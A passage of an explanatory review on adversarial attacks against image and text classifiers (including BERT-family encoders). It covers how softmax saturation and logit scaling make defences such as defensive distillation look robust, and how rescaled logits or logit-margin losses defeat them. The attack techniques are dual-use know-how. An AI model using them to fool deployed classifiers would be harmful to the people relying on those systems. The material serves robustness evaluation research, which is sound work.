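| NI-FGSM, ten steps with momentum | 100.0% | 66.5% | 15.4% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% |

I-FGSM succeeds twice as often as FGSM on the source network, which it has access to, but clearly less often on the other two networks. GRA, a more recent gradient-based attack, does slightly worse than NI-FGSM on the source network but succeeds three times as often on ViT, which has a very different architecture. Which attack is stronger therefore depends on whether the attacker has access to the target model. A white-box test of a particular model's robustness only needs to establish whether an error exists within the budget, and an example that fools only that model is enough to prove that one does.

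### A detector that looks for unnatural logits

If no genuine image produces a logit of 4,000, a defender can simply reject any image that does. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, built a detector on this idea. For each class they collected the logits of correctly classified training images and found the first and third quartiles, $Q_1$ and $Q_3$. The detector flags any image whose top logit exceeds

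$$Q_3 + k\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

The bracket is the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the values. Statisticians often use this rule to find outliers because it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and a few extreme values hardly affect it. A larger $k$ gives fewer false alarms on genuine images:

| Data set and network | $k=1.5$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ | $k=5$ | Smallest $k$ with no false alarms |
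|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.1% | 0.004% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, extended LeNet-5 | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0% | 4.9 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.004% | 0% | 4.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.009% | 0% | 0% | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.001% | 0% | 4.9 |

These rates are low, and at $k=3$ they never exceed 0.07%. The values in the last column were picked after checking both the training and the test images, so they are less impressive than they look, and new images could still set off an alarm.

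The paper's figures, from 26% on MNIST to 89% for Inception-v3 on ImageNet, don't measure the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected, as it claims. They come from a formula that subtracts the threshold from the highest logit an attack reached for a class, then divides by that highest logit. The result is the share of the logit range that lies above the threshold, regardless of how many examples fall there. For example, if the threshold is 50 and the most extreme adversarial example reaches 500, the formula gives 90%. If the other 999 examples are at 40, the detector catches one in a thousand.

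An attacker who knows about the detector can cap the logit during the attack. Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the detector only as a lightweight first check in front of other defences. They argue that the cap narrows the attacker's choices considerably, especially for large images, but they don't measure how much it affects success rate or perturbation size. There is reason to expect a small effect, because the wrong class's logit only has to be slightly higher than the others. The threshold is also higher than almost any logit from a genuine image, so the attacker can still use the normal range of logits.

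### Attacks that raise logits directly

Experiments with a fixed budget give a better test of whether logits matter for transfer. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, studied targeted transfer, where the second model has to give the particular wrong class that the attacker chose. They compared ordinary cross-entropy with a very simple alternative, the negative of the target class's logit:

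$$L_{\text{logit}} = -z_t$$

Minimizing this loss raises the target logit regardless of the other logits. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the target logit has size $1 - p_t$, so it shrinks toward 0 as the source model's probability for the target class, $p_t$, approaches 1, whereas the gradient of the logit loss always has size 1.

Zhao and colleagues used cross-entropy and the logit loss to make adversarial examples from 1,000 images on a ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255, and tested them on a DenseNet-121. After 20 steps, the transfer rates were close, at 26.9% for cross-entropy and 29.3% for the logit loss. After 300 steps, they were 42.6% and 72.5%. In an earlier version of the paper, they write that both attacks did "equally perfect" on the source model, so anyone who judged these examples by confidence on the ResNet-50 would have missed the difference. This comparison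 supports Ozbulak and colleagues' claim about softmax better than their own experiment does, because the images, budget and number of steps were the same for both losses.

The logit loss's advantage depends on the task. When Zhao and colleagues sent adversarial examples to Google's commercial image-recognition service, the logit loss produced the chosen class for 18 of 100 images and cross-entropy did so for 7. When any wrong answer counted, both succeeded on 51. When the target was the class the model already ranked second, cross-entropy did better, succeeding 89.9% of the time compared with 83.8% for the logit loss.

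That last result may not be dependable. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, followed the same settings and found that cross-entropy trailed the logit loss even for the second-ranked class, 77.4% to 83.7%. For the lowest-ranked class, cross-entropy reached 7.0%, compared with 25.1% in Zhao and colleagues' paper. The two papers report similar results for the logit loss.

Weng and colleagues studied why cross-entropy transfers badly. They tracked the target logit's lead over those of the other classes and found that it rose quickly in the first few steps, then leveled off, typically around 10, when the softmax output was nearly 1. They then divided the logits by a temperature before computing cross-entropy, so that the output gets near 1 only at a much larger lead. They also tried an "angle" loss, which depends on the direction of the network's final features relative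 to the target class but not on their size. The table gives targeted transfer to DenseNet-121 from two source models.

| Objective | From ResNet-50, 20 steps | From ResNet-50, 300 steps | From VGG-16, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, $T=0.5$ | 13.2% | 19.5% | 0.1% |
| Cross-entropy, $T=1$ | 27.0% | 42.7% | 0.3% |
| Cross-entropy, $T=5$ | 33.3% | 77.8% | 7.8% |
| Cross-entropy, $T=10$ | 31.6% | 77.0% | 11.7% |
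| Logit loss | 31.4% | 71.8% | 13.9% |
| Angle loss | 38.9% | 77.2% | 0.5% |

When adversarial examples are crafted on ResNet-50, cross-entropy at $T=5$ transfers better than the logit loss, even though it still uses softmax. Transfer is therefore limited by softmax saturating too early at $T=1$ for these networks, not by softmax itself. When the examples are crafted on VGG-16, however, the logit loss transfers better, and no single temperature is best for both source networks.

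The logit loss turns out to be nearly the same thing as cross-entropy at a very high temperature. Let $W_i$ be the weights that turn the network's final features into the logit of class $i$. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to those features is

$$-\frac{1}{T} \sum_i p_i \, (W_t - W_i)$$

At a high temperature, all $N$ probabilities are close to $1/N$, so the weights of all the classes roughly cancel. This leaves a gradient of about $-W_t/T$, while the gradient of the logit loss is $-W_t$. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel, so dividing by $T$ doesn't change its step. Consistent with this, transfer from ResNet-50 after 300 steps was 72.3% at $T=100$ and 71.8% with the logit loss.

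Two of the findings count against using logit height to measure strength. The angle loss does not reward larger features, which are the easy way to get very large logits, but it transferred better than the logit loss from ResNet-50. (From VGG-16 it failed almost completely, and Weng and colleagues have no explanation.) Under ordinary cross-entropy, the target's logit peaked early and then declined along with the rival logits, while transfer kept rising from 27.0% at 20 steps to 42.7% at 300.

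It isn't settled whether the target's lead over the other classes is the better guide. Weng and colleagues say this lead should keep growing. But Zhao and colleagues found that adversarial examples made with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which optimizes the lead directly, transferred consistently worse than those made by only raising the target logit. They suspect that lowering the other logits interferes with raising the target's.

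Later papers mostly build on these results. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) cites the logit loss and temperature scaling as known improvements on cross-entropy for targeted transfer. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) replaces the hand-picked temperature with logit normalization and reports higher transfer than the logit loss. It cites the study of logit margins as earlier work by the same group, so it isn't an independent confirmation. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025) applies the logit loss to satellite and aerial images and adds a penalty that keeps the perturbation smooth.

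Cross-entropy can also do worse than the margin for a reason that has little to do with saturation. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) ran Square Attack, a black-box attack based on random changes, on a ResNet-50. The attack succeeded on 85.0% of images when guided by cross-entropy and 98.7% when guided by the margin. When it picked one wrong class early and kept targeting it, the success rate with cross-entropy rose to 98.0%. Square Attack doesn't rely on transfer, and most of the gap closed without any change to softmax, so the gap came mostly from the lack of a consistent target.

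### What raising kappa does for transfer

Other evidence suggests that high confidence can mark a stronger adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner trained two handwritten-digit classifiers, each on one half of the MNIST training data, and tested whether adversarial examples made on one also fooled the other. They varied kappa, the minimum margin by which the wrong class's logit must exceed all others, from 0 to 40. The share of examples that transferred rose linearly until kappa reached about 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second model was trained with defensive distillation, which uses another network's softened probabilities as training labels, transfer reached 100% only at a kappa of 40.

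Carlini and Wagner call these "high-confidence adversarial examples" and recommend them as a test for any new defence. The test is sensible because an example that has only just crossed one model's boundary will often be classified correctly by another model with a slightly different boundary. But kappa is a difference between logits, and confidence barely changes once that difference is large. With ten classes, a lead of 10 already guarantees a confidence of at least 0.9996. About half of the improvement in transfer came between leads of 10 and 20, where confidence always rounds to 1.000. Below a lead of 10, confidence is somewhat informative, and an evaluator who discarded every example under 0.9 would mainly discard those that barely fooled the first model, as long as the attack was raising only one class.

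The perturbation also grows with kappa, since the smallest change that gives a lead of 20 can't be smaller than the one that gives a lead of 10. Some of the extra transfer may therefore come from changing the image more. When Zhao and colleagues varied kappa on ImageNet with the perturbation budget fixed at 16/255, transfer improved up to a point and then got worse.

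## Why can a change of logit scale make a defence look robust?

A gap of 20 between the top two logits can be large on one network and trivial on another, because nothing fixes the scale of a network's logits. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 100 makes every logit 100 times as large. This has the same effect as setting the softmax temperature to 0.01, so the predicted class for every possible image stays the same.

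Let $g$ be the original network and $\alpha g$ the same network with its logits multiplied by a positive constant $\alpha$. The scaling doesn't change which logit is largest, so the two networks have exactly the same adversarial examples and the same true robust accuracy. If PGD leaves $g$ with 40% accuracy and $\alpha g$ with 80%, the attack on $\alpha g$ has missed adversarial examples that it found on $g$. Testing $\alpha g$ on the images saved from the attack on $g$ would show this, because its accuracy on them would also be 40%.

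### How the gradient rounds to zero

PGD misses these examples because of the way cross-entropy depends on the logits. The loss can be written as

$$L = -z_y + \log \sum_{j} e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_k$ is $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the softmax probability $p_k$. The first term contributes $-1$ for the true class and nothing for the others. The gradient with respect to the logits is therefore the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted from the true class's entry. For the logits (2, 1, 0) used earlier, with the first class true, the gradient is (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090).

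An attacker changes pixels, so the attack needs the gradient with respect to the image $x$. The chain rule gives the form in which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it:

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

Every term in the loss gradient has a factor that shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain of the true class. With two classes and a gap of 20 between the logits, the wrong class has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. Multiplying the logits by 100 makes the gap 2,000 and the probability about $10^{-869}$, which the computer stores as zero. The gradients of the logits also become 100 times as large, but multiplying them by zero still gives zero.

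Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, find that the computed gradient is exactly zero when the model classifies the input correctly and its top logit exceeds the next by more than about 16.6 in half precision (16 bits), 103.3 in single precision or 744.4 in double precision.

A tiny gradient does not necessarily stop PGD. For an $L_\infty$ budget, the attack uses only the sign of each entry, so a pixel with a gradient of $2 \times 10^{-9}$ moves as far as one with a gradient of 0.3. (For an $L_2$ budget, attacks usually divide the gradient by its length, which has much the same effect.) But the sign of zero is zero, so if every entry is zero, the image stays at its random starting point however many steps the attack runs, and the evaluator measures accuracy under a little random noise.

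Rounding can also make PGD change a pixel in the wrong direction before the gradient vanishes. In single precision, $p_y$ rounds to 1 at a much smaller logit gap than the wrong classes' probabilities round to zero. Between those gaps, a program that subtracts 1 from the rounded $p_y$ sets the true class's term to zero but keeps the others. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the true class's logit by 3 units and the logit of the only other class, which has probability $p_2$, by 1. The exact gradient is $p_2(1 - 3)$, which is negative, so PGD should darken the pixel. Without the true class's term, the gradient is $p_2 \times 1$, so PGD brightens the pixel and widens the logit gap.

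Yu and Xu tested how much the gap matters by rescaling the logits at every step of PGD to hold the gap at a chosen value. They used an adversarially trained network whose natural gaps stay below 10. The attack was strongest with a gap of around 1 and weaker with larger or smaller gaps. Above the precision limit, the attack failed entirely, so measured robust accuracy equalled accuracy on unaltered images.

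The paper attributes the weaker attacks below that limit to rounding errors, but its own comparison of precisions makes this doubtful. Double precision has 29 more binary digits than single, so it should have removed nearly all the rounding error and, if that were the cause, most of the weakness. Yet the pattern was similar in all three formats, apart from the point at which the attack failed completely. A more likely cause is that rescaling changes how strongly the attack pushes towards each wrong class. It pushes towards all of them almost equally when their logits are close together, but almost entirely towards the runner-up when the logits are far apart, and the runner-up may not be the easiest class to reach.

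### Defensive distillation

The best-known defence to benefit from saturation is defensive distillation, which researchers introduced in 2016. It has four steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, except that softmax divides the logits by a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run this network on its own training images and record the softened probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, with those probabilities as its labels.
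4. Discard the first network and deploy the second at temperature 1.

The idea behind distillation was that softened labels carry extra information about how classes resemble one another, and that learning from them would prevent the overfitting thought to cause adversarial examples. According to Carlini and Wagner, distillation cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%.

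The change of temperature between steps 3 and 4 has the same effect as multiplying the logits by 100. If a two-class network learns to give the right class a probability of 0.99 during training, the gap between its logits after division by the temperature must be $\log 99$, about 4.6, so the gap between the raw logits must be about 460. At temperature 1, the softmax uses this raw gap, and the wrong class's probability drops to about $10^{-200}$, which single precision stores as zero. The gradient of cross-entropy is then also zero, so an attack that follows it makes no progress.

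Carlini and Wagner built three new attacks, one for each of the distances $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. They compared several objectives and found that the choice could dramatically change an attack's effectiveness. They chose the logit difference with kappa given earlier, which saturated probabilities don't affect. All three attacks found adversarial examples for 100% of images, on both distilled and ordinary networks. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary network also transferred to distilled ones, which confirms the result without using the distilled network's gradients.

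*Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison with attacks that share the same budget. It tested distillation and gradient inhibition, two defences that rely on making the input gradient vanish. The attacks were one-step FGSM, 30-step PGD on cross-entropy, and a 30-step attack on Carlini and Wagner's loss. The table gives the accuracy that remained under attack.

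| Data set and training | FGSM | PGD, cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no defence | 23.4% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| MNIST, distillation | 97.3% | 97.1% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, gradient inhibition | 98.3% | 97.8% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.3% | 92.3% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 7.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, distillation | 72.6% | 72.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, gradient inhibition | 79.8% | 79.7% | 0.1% |
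| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 55.7% | 39.6% | 38.7% |

An evaluator who ran only PGD would have ranked both masked defences well above adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, gradient inhibition appears twice as robust as adversarial training, although it protects almost no images. The FGSM column gives a sign of the problem. Thirty steps of PGD lower the masked networks' accuracy barely more than a single step does, whereas the extra steps lower the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by another 16 points.

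Yu and colleagues also found that a publicly released adversarially trained ImageNet model kept 45.7% accuracy under PGD but only 12.5% under the Carlini–Wagner loss. They attribute this difference to saturation, as they do the others, but they publish no gradients or logit gaps for that model, so it is a weaker example. Adversarial training also tends to lower confidence, so something else may have weakened PGD.

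*Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch software library, demonstrates the remedy. It replaces the cross-entropy in PGD with a difference of logits, and the example model's robust accuracy comes out at 0.00.

### Dividing one model's logits

Distillation involves two rounds of training, so a distilled network differs from an ordinary one in more than scale. To isolate scale, Croce and Hein took a trained CIFAR-10 network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (Atzmon and colleagues, 2019) and divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. For each version, they ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy against 1,000 test images, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031, and recorded the share of gradient entries that were exactly zero.

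With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a large enough constant removed the zeros, and measured robust accuracy fell sharply. All four versions of the model make identical decisions, so the entire drop corrects an overestimate in the first measurement.

The constant had to be this large because the logits were so large. Yu and Xu plotted the gap between the two largest logits for the same defence and found values in the thousands, up to about 25,000. Dividing a gap of 10,000 by 10 still leaves 1,000, far above the single-precision limit of about 103. Dividing it by 1,000 leaves 10, which is within the limit.

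In Croce and Hein's main tests, which used all 10,000 test images, the network classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. An improved version of PGD that adjusts its own step size but still uses cross-entropy lowered accuracy only to 79.67%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 47.99%, and AutoAttack, which includes both attacks, lowered it to 40.22%. The cross-entropy attack therefore succeeded on only about one in 25 of the images that AutoAttack caused the network to misclassify.

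The network's developers hadn't been misled by this. They had reported 43.17% robust accuracy, within three points of AutoAttack's figure, so their own evaluation must have used an attack that worked. The developers of another CIFAR-10 network claimed 31.4% robust accuracy when they introduced it, but its robust accuracy was 89.48% under the improved cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein didn't run the rescaling experiment on that network, so its logit scale is only one possible reason for these overestimates.

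A training method can also make a network's apparent robustness depend on logit scale without setting a temperature. Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) gives some training examples more weight in the loss, and its developers reported state-of-the-art robustness on CIFAR-10. Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, found that the reweighting biased the model towards certain samples and left it vulnerable to attacks that rescale the logits. GAIRAT still beat ordinary adversarial training, so some of the improvement was real.

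### Making the logits smaller

Dividing logits helps an attack on a saturated network, but it can also flatter a defence when the evaluator reports a score based on probabilities. Yu and colleagues give a striking example. They define a robustness score as 1 divided by the largest change in the model's output probabilities that an attacker can cause within the budget. They measure that change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. A model whose probabilities hardly move gets a high score. They then multiplied and divided the logits of two small CIFAR-10 networks by 100:

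| Network | Original logits | Multiplied by 100 | Divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.96 | 0.012 | 1,677.8 |
| Adversarially trained | 39.6 | 5.33 | 377,443.3 |

With its logits divided by 100, the undefended network scores over 40 times as high as the adversarially trained network does with its original logits. Yet PGD reduces the undefended network's accuracy to 0.0%. The division makes all ten probabilities almost equal on every image, so no perturbation can change them much, but a very small change is enough to alter which is largest. Yu and colleagues noticed the problem and added a step that divides the logits by their largest absolute value. With this step, the undefended network's score stayed between 57.9 and 59.5 at all three scales.

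Several defences shrink or flatten the logits during training instead:

- Adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty when the logits for an image differ from those for an attacked copy of it. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) introduced it, along with a cheaper variant that pairs unaltered images.
- Logit squeezing penalizes large logits directly.
- Label smoothing changes the training target. With ten classes and 10% smoothing, the network aims for a probability of 0.91 on the true class and 0.01 on each of the others, instead of 1 and 0.

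With label smoothing, the training loss is lowest at a logit gap of $\log 91$, about 4.5, whereas with ordinary labels a wider gap always reduces the loss a little further. At a gap of 4.5, the true class's entry in the gradient is −0.09, which floating-point arithmetic can represent easily, so saturation does not explain a failure of PGD on such a network.

PGD can also fail when squeezing the logits makes the probabilities of ten classes nearly equal. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is then about −0.9 for the true class and 0.1 for each wrong one. PGD still pushes the true class's logit down, but it gives equal weight to raising each of the other nine, when only one needs to overtake the true class. The image may be close to the boundary with just one class, in which case most of that weight goes to the other eight.

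Only better attacks can show whether these defences work, because the invariance argument doesn't cover a penalty applied during training, which changes the network's weights and therefore its decisions. Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing kept 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under white-box PGD. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye reduced such a network's accuracy to 0.6% using the kind of attack the defence was meant to resist.

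Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues reported more mixed results in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). They found that logit squeezing and clean logit pairing only made adversarial examples harder for gradient-based attacks to find. Adversarial logit pairing seemed to add some robustness, especially when combined with adversarial training, but much less than its developers had claimed. The results also depended heavily on PGD's settings, and Croce and Hein cite the paper as evidence that a poor choice of step size can change the result.

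Mosbach and colleagues didn't test label smoothing. Shafahi and colleagues proposed label smoothing together with logit squeezing in 2019 as a low-compute replacement for adversarial training, but they also added random noise to the training images, so their results don't isolate the effect of smoothed labels.

### A 2025 claim for high training temperatures

The combination that made distillation look strong has since returned without the distillation. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, trained ordinary classifiers at temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and then tested them at temperature 1. They report that high training temperatures bring "enormous robustness" against untargeted gradient-based attacks. These are their results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255:

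| Training temperature | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

A network trained without adversarial examples loses less than one percentage point of accuracy under PGD. The top RobustBench entry described earlier had 66.58% robust accuracy on the same data set at the same budget. A different type of network, a vision transformer trained at temperature 100, gave a similar result, with 97.87% accuracy under PGD.

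Attacking at temperature 1 weakens the gradients of a network trained at temperature 100. The network learns logits suited to division by 100, so removing the division saturates softmax. Xuan and colleagues generate their attacks at temperature 1 and argue that this makes the test fair, because a high temperature then doesn't weaken the gradients. For these networks, attacking at temperature 100 would have restored the gradients.

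The jump in accuracy from 0.56% to 91.09% between training temperatures of 10 and 30 also looks like saturation. If the typical gap is 8 after division by the training temperature, the raw gap is 80 at temperature 10, below the single-precision limit, and 240 at temperature 30, well above it. The paper doesn't report gaps, so this is a guess, but gradual learning of more robust features would be unlikely to produce such a large jump in one step. Xuan and colleagues also plot the logits before and after the attack, and for the high-temperature networks the two sets are nearly identical. They take this as a sign of robustness, but an attack that never changed the input would produce the same result.

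Their own explanation is based on the finding that training at a high temperature places an image's features almost equally far from all the wrong classes, so no class is an obvious target for an untargeted attack. They add that the gradient becomes weak. This may well be true of the networks, but it explains only why one attack lacks a clear direction. An image can still have an adversarial example in the direction of any of the nine wrong classes.

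The paper concedes that the networks are not robust to targeted attacks. It also excludes two of AutoAttack's components, arguing that they choose a target class and so are not truly untargeted. That distinction doesn't support the claim of robustness, because robust accuracy counts any misclassification within the perturbation budget, whether or not the attack chose a target class.

The only attacks in the paper were PGD and Carlini–Wagner, and neither was fully independent of logit scale. The paper describes both as based on standard cross-entropy, but the objective that Carlini and Wagner published uses logits, and the large difference between the two columns suggests that the paper's version of their attack did too. A logit-based objective avoids saturation, though its value still grows with the logits.

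Even so, the second attack shows that the network trained at temperature 100 has a robust accuracy of at most 37.32%. The true figure is probably much lower, because this version of the attack was weak. It left the network trained at temperature 1 with 19.19% accuracy, whereas PGD reduced that network to 0%. Yu and colleagues had also reduced undefended CIFAR-10 networks to 0.0% with the same type of loss and the same budget. Dividing the logits by 100 and rerunning PGD would have taken one extra line of code.

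Xuan and colleagues also tried combining high temperature with adversarial training, which is a more plausible use for it. They applied the temperature only to the part of the training loss that comes from unaltered images. Accuracy under PGD rose from 42.63% at temperature 1 to 49.16% at temperature 70, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.67% to 84.28%. A gain of that size could be real, but they tested these networks only with PGD on cross-entropy, and this change in training can enlarge the logits.

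## Does the same illusion arise in text classifiers?

Most attacks on text classifiers don't follow a gradient the way PGD does, because a word can't be nudged by a small amount. Instead, they try edits and measure how the classifier's probabilities change. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) showed that these attacks can also fail on classifiers that give PGD zero gradients. Scaling up the logits of a film-review classifier tripled its measured accuracy under one common attack without changing any of its predictions.

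### How a word-substitution attack picks its edits

TextFooler, one of the best-known of these attacks, works roughly as follows:

1. Delete each word of the text in turn and record how far the true class's probability falls. Rank the words by the size of the fall.
2. Take the highest-ranked word and try a list of synonyms, leaving out any that change the sentence's meaning too much.
3. If a synonym changes the predicted class, stop. Otherwise keep the synonym that lowers the true class's probability most, provided that it lowers it at all.
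4. Go on to the next word.

Suppose a review's true class leads by 5 logits, and an attacker can find three substitutions that each cut the lead by 2. The table shows the true class's probability after each substitution for the original model and for two rescaled copies.

| Substitutions | Logit lead | Original model | Logits × 100 | Logits ÷ 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.993 | 1 | 0.50000125 |
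| 1 | 3 | 0.953 | 1 | 0.50000075 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.731 | 1 | 0.50000025 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.269 | 0 | 0.49999975 |

On the original model, the probability falls at every step, and the attack reaches the third substitution. On the overconfident copy, the first substitution appears to have no effect, so the attack discards it. It also discards the other two after trying each alone, and never finds the combination that works.

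The underconfident copy still gives a very faint signal. Near 0.5, single-precision numbers are about 0.00000006 apart, and each substitution moves the probability by only about eight times that spacing. Smaller differences between synonyms are lost to rounding. With more than two classes, the same thing happens near 1 divided by the number of classes.

### One classifier at three logit scales

Raina and colleagues tested three widely used language encoders, DeBERTa, RoBERTa and BERT, which they had trained to classify text. Their experiments on false robustness used three data sets: Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews, two classes), Emotions (tweets, six classes) and AGNews (news articles, four classes). They ran four attacks from the TextAttack software library at its default settings:

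- TextFooler.
- PWWS, which also swaps in synonyms but ranks words by multiplying a word's influence by the effect of its best synonym.
- BAE, which takes its replacement words from a language model.
- DeepWordBug, which misspells words. (Raina and colleagues call it a white-box attack, but the title of the paper that introduced it says black-box.)

The ordinary DeBERTa model classified 88.96% of unaltered Rotten Tomatoes reviews correctly and 17.82% under the TextFooler attack. Scaling up its logits raised its mean confidence from 97.08% to 99.98% and its accuracy under TextFooler to 54.35%. Its accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack rose from 20.11% to 65.60%.

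Scaling the logits down until mean confidence was 50.00007% had a smaller effect. Accuracy rose to 20.98% under TextFooler and 32.18% under DeepWordBug. On AGNews, though, the underconfident copy's accuracy under TextFooler was 59.17%, compared with 31.63% for the original and 84.79% for the overconfident copy.

BAE was the exception on Rotten Tomatoes, where scaling up the logits raised accuracy under attack only from 31.39% to 37.71%. The paper gives no explanation. Perhaps more of BAE's successes come from a single replacement, since an attack can detect a changed label at any logit scale.

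To see what had gone wrong, Raina and colleagues compared how the attacks ranked each review's words on the ordinary and the overconfident model. The average rank correlation was 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler, where 1 would mean identical orders. Rounding is a better description of this than their own, which is noise in the signal. With two classes, the true class's probability always rises with its logit's lead over the other class, so in exact arithmetic TextFooler would rank the words identically at every temperature. Once the probabilities round to 1, the words tie and their order is arbitrary.

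### Overconfidence by accident

A training method can distort a classifier's confidence without anyone intending it. By contrast, a developer who multiplied the logits by a large number would know they had done so, and nobody would deploy a classifier with a confidence of 50.00007%. One training method that can have this unintended effect is DDi-AT, which Raina and colleagues adapted for text from Danskin's descent direction, a method Latorre and colleagues introduced in 2023 for adversarial training of image classifiers. At each training step, DDi-AT makes several adversarial changes to a text's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its words. It combines the resulting gradients into one direction meant to reduce the worst loss, then rescales that direction to length 1.

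With DDi-AT, the DeBERTa model had 87.90% accuracy on unaltered reviews and an apparent 56.54% under TextFooler, compared with at most 22.36% for ordinary adversarial training. But the DDi-AT model's mean confidence was 99.97%, and still 99.91% on attacked reviews.

The high confidence came from gradient normalization, the rescaling to length 1. When Raina and colleagues removed it, mean confidence fell to 96.98%, about the same as for ordinary training. When they replaced it with gradient clipping, which shortens a gradient only if it exceeds a limit, mean confidence was 97.16%. Adding normalization to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, raised confidence to 99.96% and accuracy under TextFooler to 47.22%.

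These ablations identify the cause but don't explain how it works. A likely explanation is that normalization gives batches the model already classifies almost perfectly as much weight as difficult ones. Without normalization, these easy batches have tiny gradients and hardly affect training. With it, they push the model to reduce their loss further, and the easiest way to do that is to make the logits larger.

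### Two ways to recalibrate before attacking

Raina and colleagues propose that an evaluator attack a rescaled copy of the model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a temperature.
2. Make a copy of the model that divides its logits by that temperature.
3. Run the attack on the copy and save the altered texts.
4. Score those texts on the original model.

The last step keeps the test fair because the reported accuracy is that of the model people will use. The copy only helps the attacker search. Dividing by a temperature never changes the predicted class, so the original misclassifies the same texts as the copy, apart from rare ties caused by rounding.

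Other recalibration methods lack this guarantee. Raina and colleagues found that a multi-class version of Platt scaling, which also learns its correction from data, was unstable. It left the overconfident model at 34.55% under TextFooler, with a standard deviation of 17.90 points across training runs, and raised the underconfident one to 70.33%.

They offer two ways to choose the temperature. Calibration picks the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on unaltered validation texts:

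$$T_a = \arg\min_T \sum_i -\log p_{y_i}(x_i; T)$$

Here $p_{y_i}(x_i; T)$ is the true class's probability for text $x_i$ at temperature $T$. Temperature search instead picks the value that gives the lowest accuracy under attack. Their program runs DeepWordBug on the validation set at temperatures 1 and 10. If accuracy is lower at 10, the program searches between 1 and a million; otherwise, it searches between almost zero and 1. It then narrows the range with Brent's method, a standard way to find the lowest point of a curve without using its gradient.

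The table gives DeBERTa's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes before and after each remedy. "Normalized" means training used gradient normalization, and a dash means the paper gives no result.

| Model | TextFooler | Calibrated | Searched | DeepWordBug | Calibrated | Searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.82% | 17.80% | – | 20.11% | 20.05% | – |
| Logits scaled up | 54.35% | 17.82% | 17.82% | 65.60% | 21.64% | 21.06% |
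| Logits scaled down | 20.98% | 21.89% | 17.82% | 32.18% | 31.52% | 21.98% |
| DDi-AT | 56.54% | 18.36% | 18.88% | 66.73% | 22.89% | 22.28% |
| Ordinary, normalized | 47.22% | 18.79% | – | 59.10% | 21.11% | – |
| PGD training, normalized | 58.02% | 17.73% | – | 67.02% | 25.74% | – |

Calibration removes almost all of the overconfident models' apparent robustness. Under TextFooler, DDi-AT's advantage over ordinary training shrinks from 39 points to less than one. Calibration hardly changes the result for the ordinarily trained model, so its overconfidence doesn't seem to hinder these attacks much.

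Some of DDi-AT's robustness can be real. The version in the table used three PGD steps to find each adversarial change during training. With seven steps, accuracy under DeepWordBug was 44.50% before calibration and 30.93% after, still well above the ordinary model's 20.11%.

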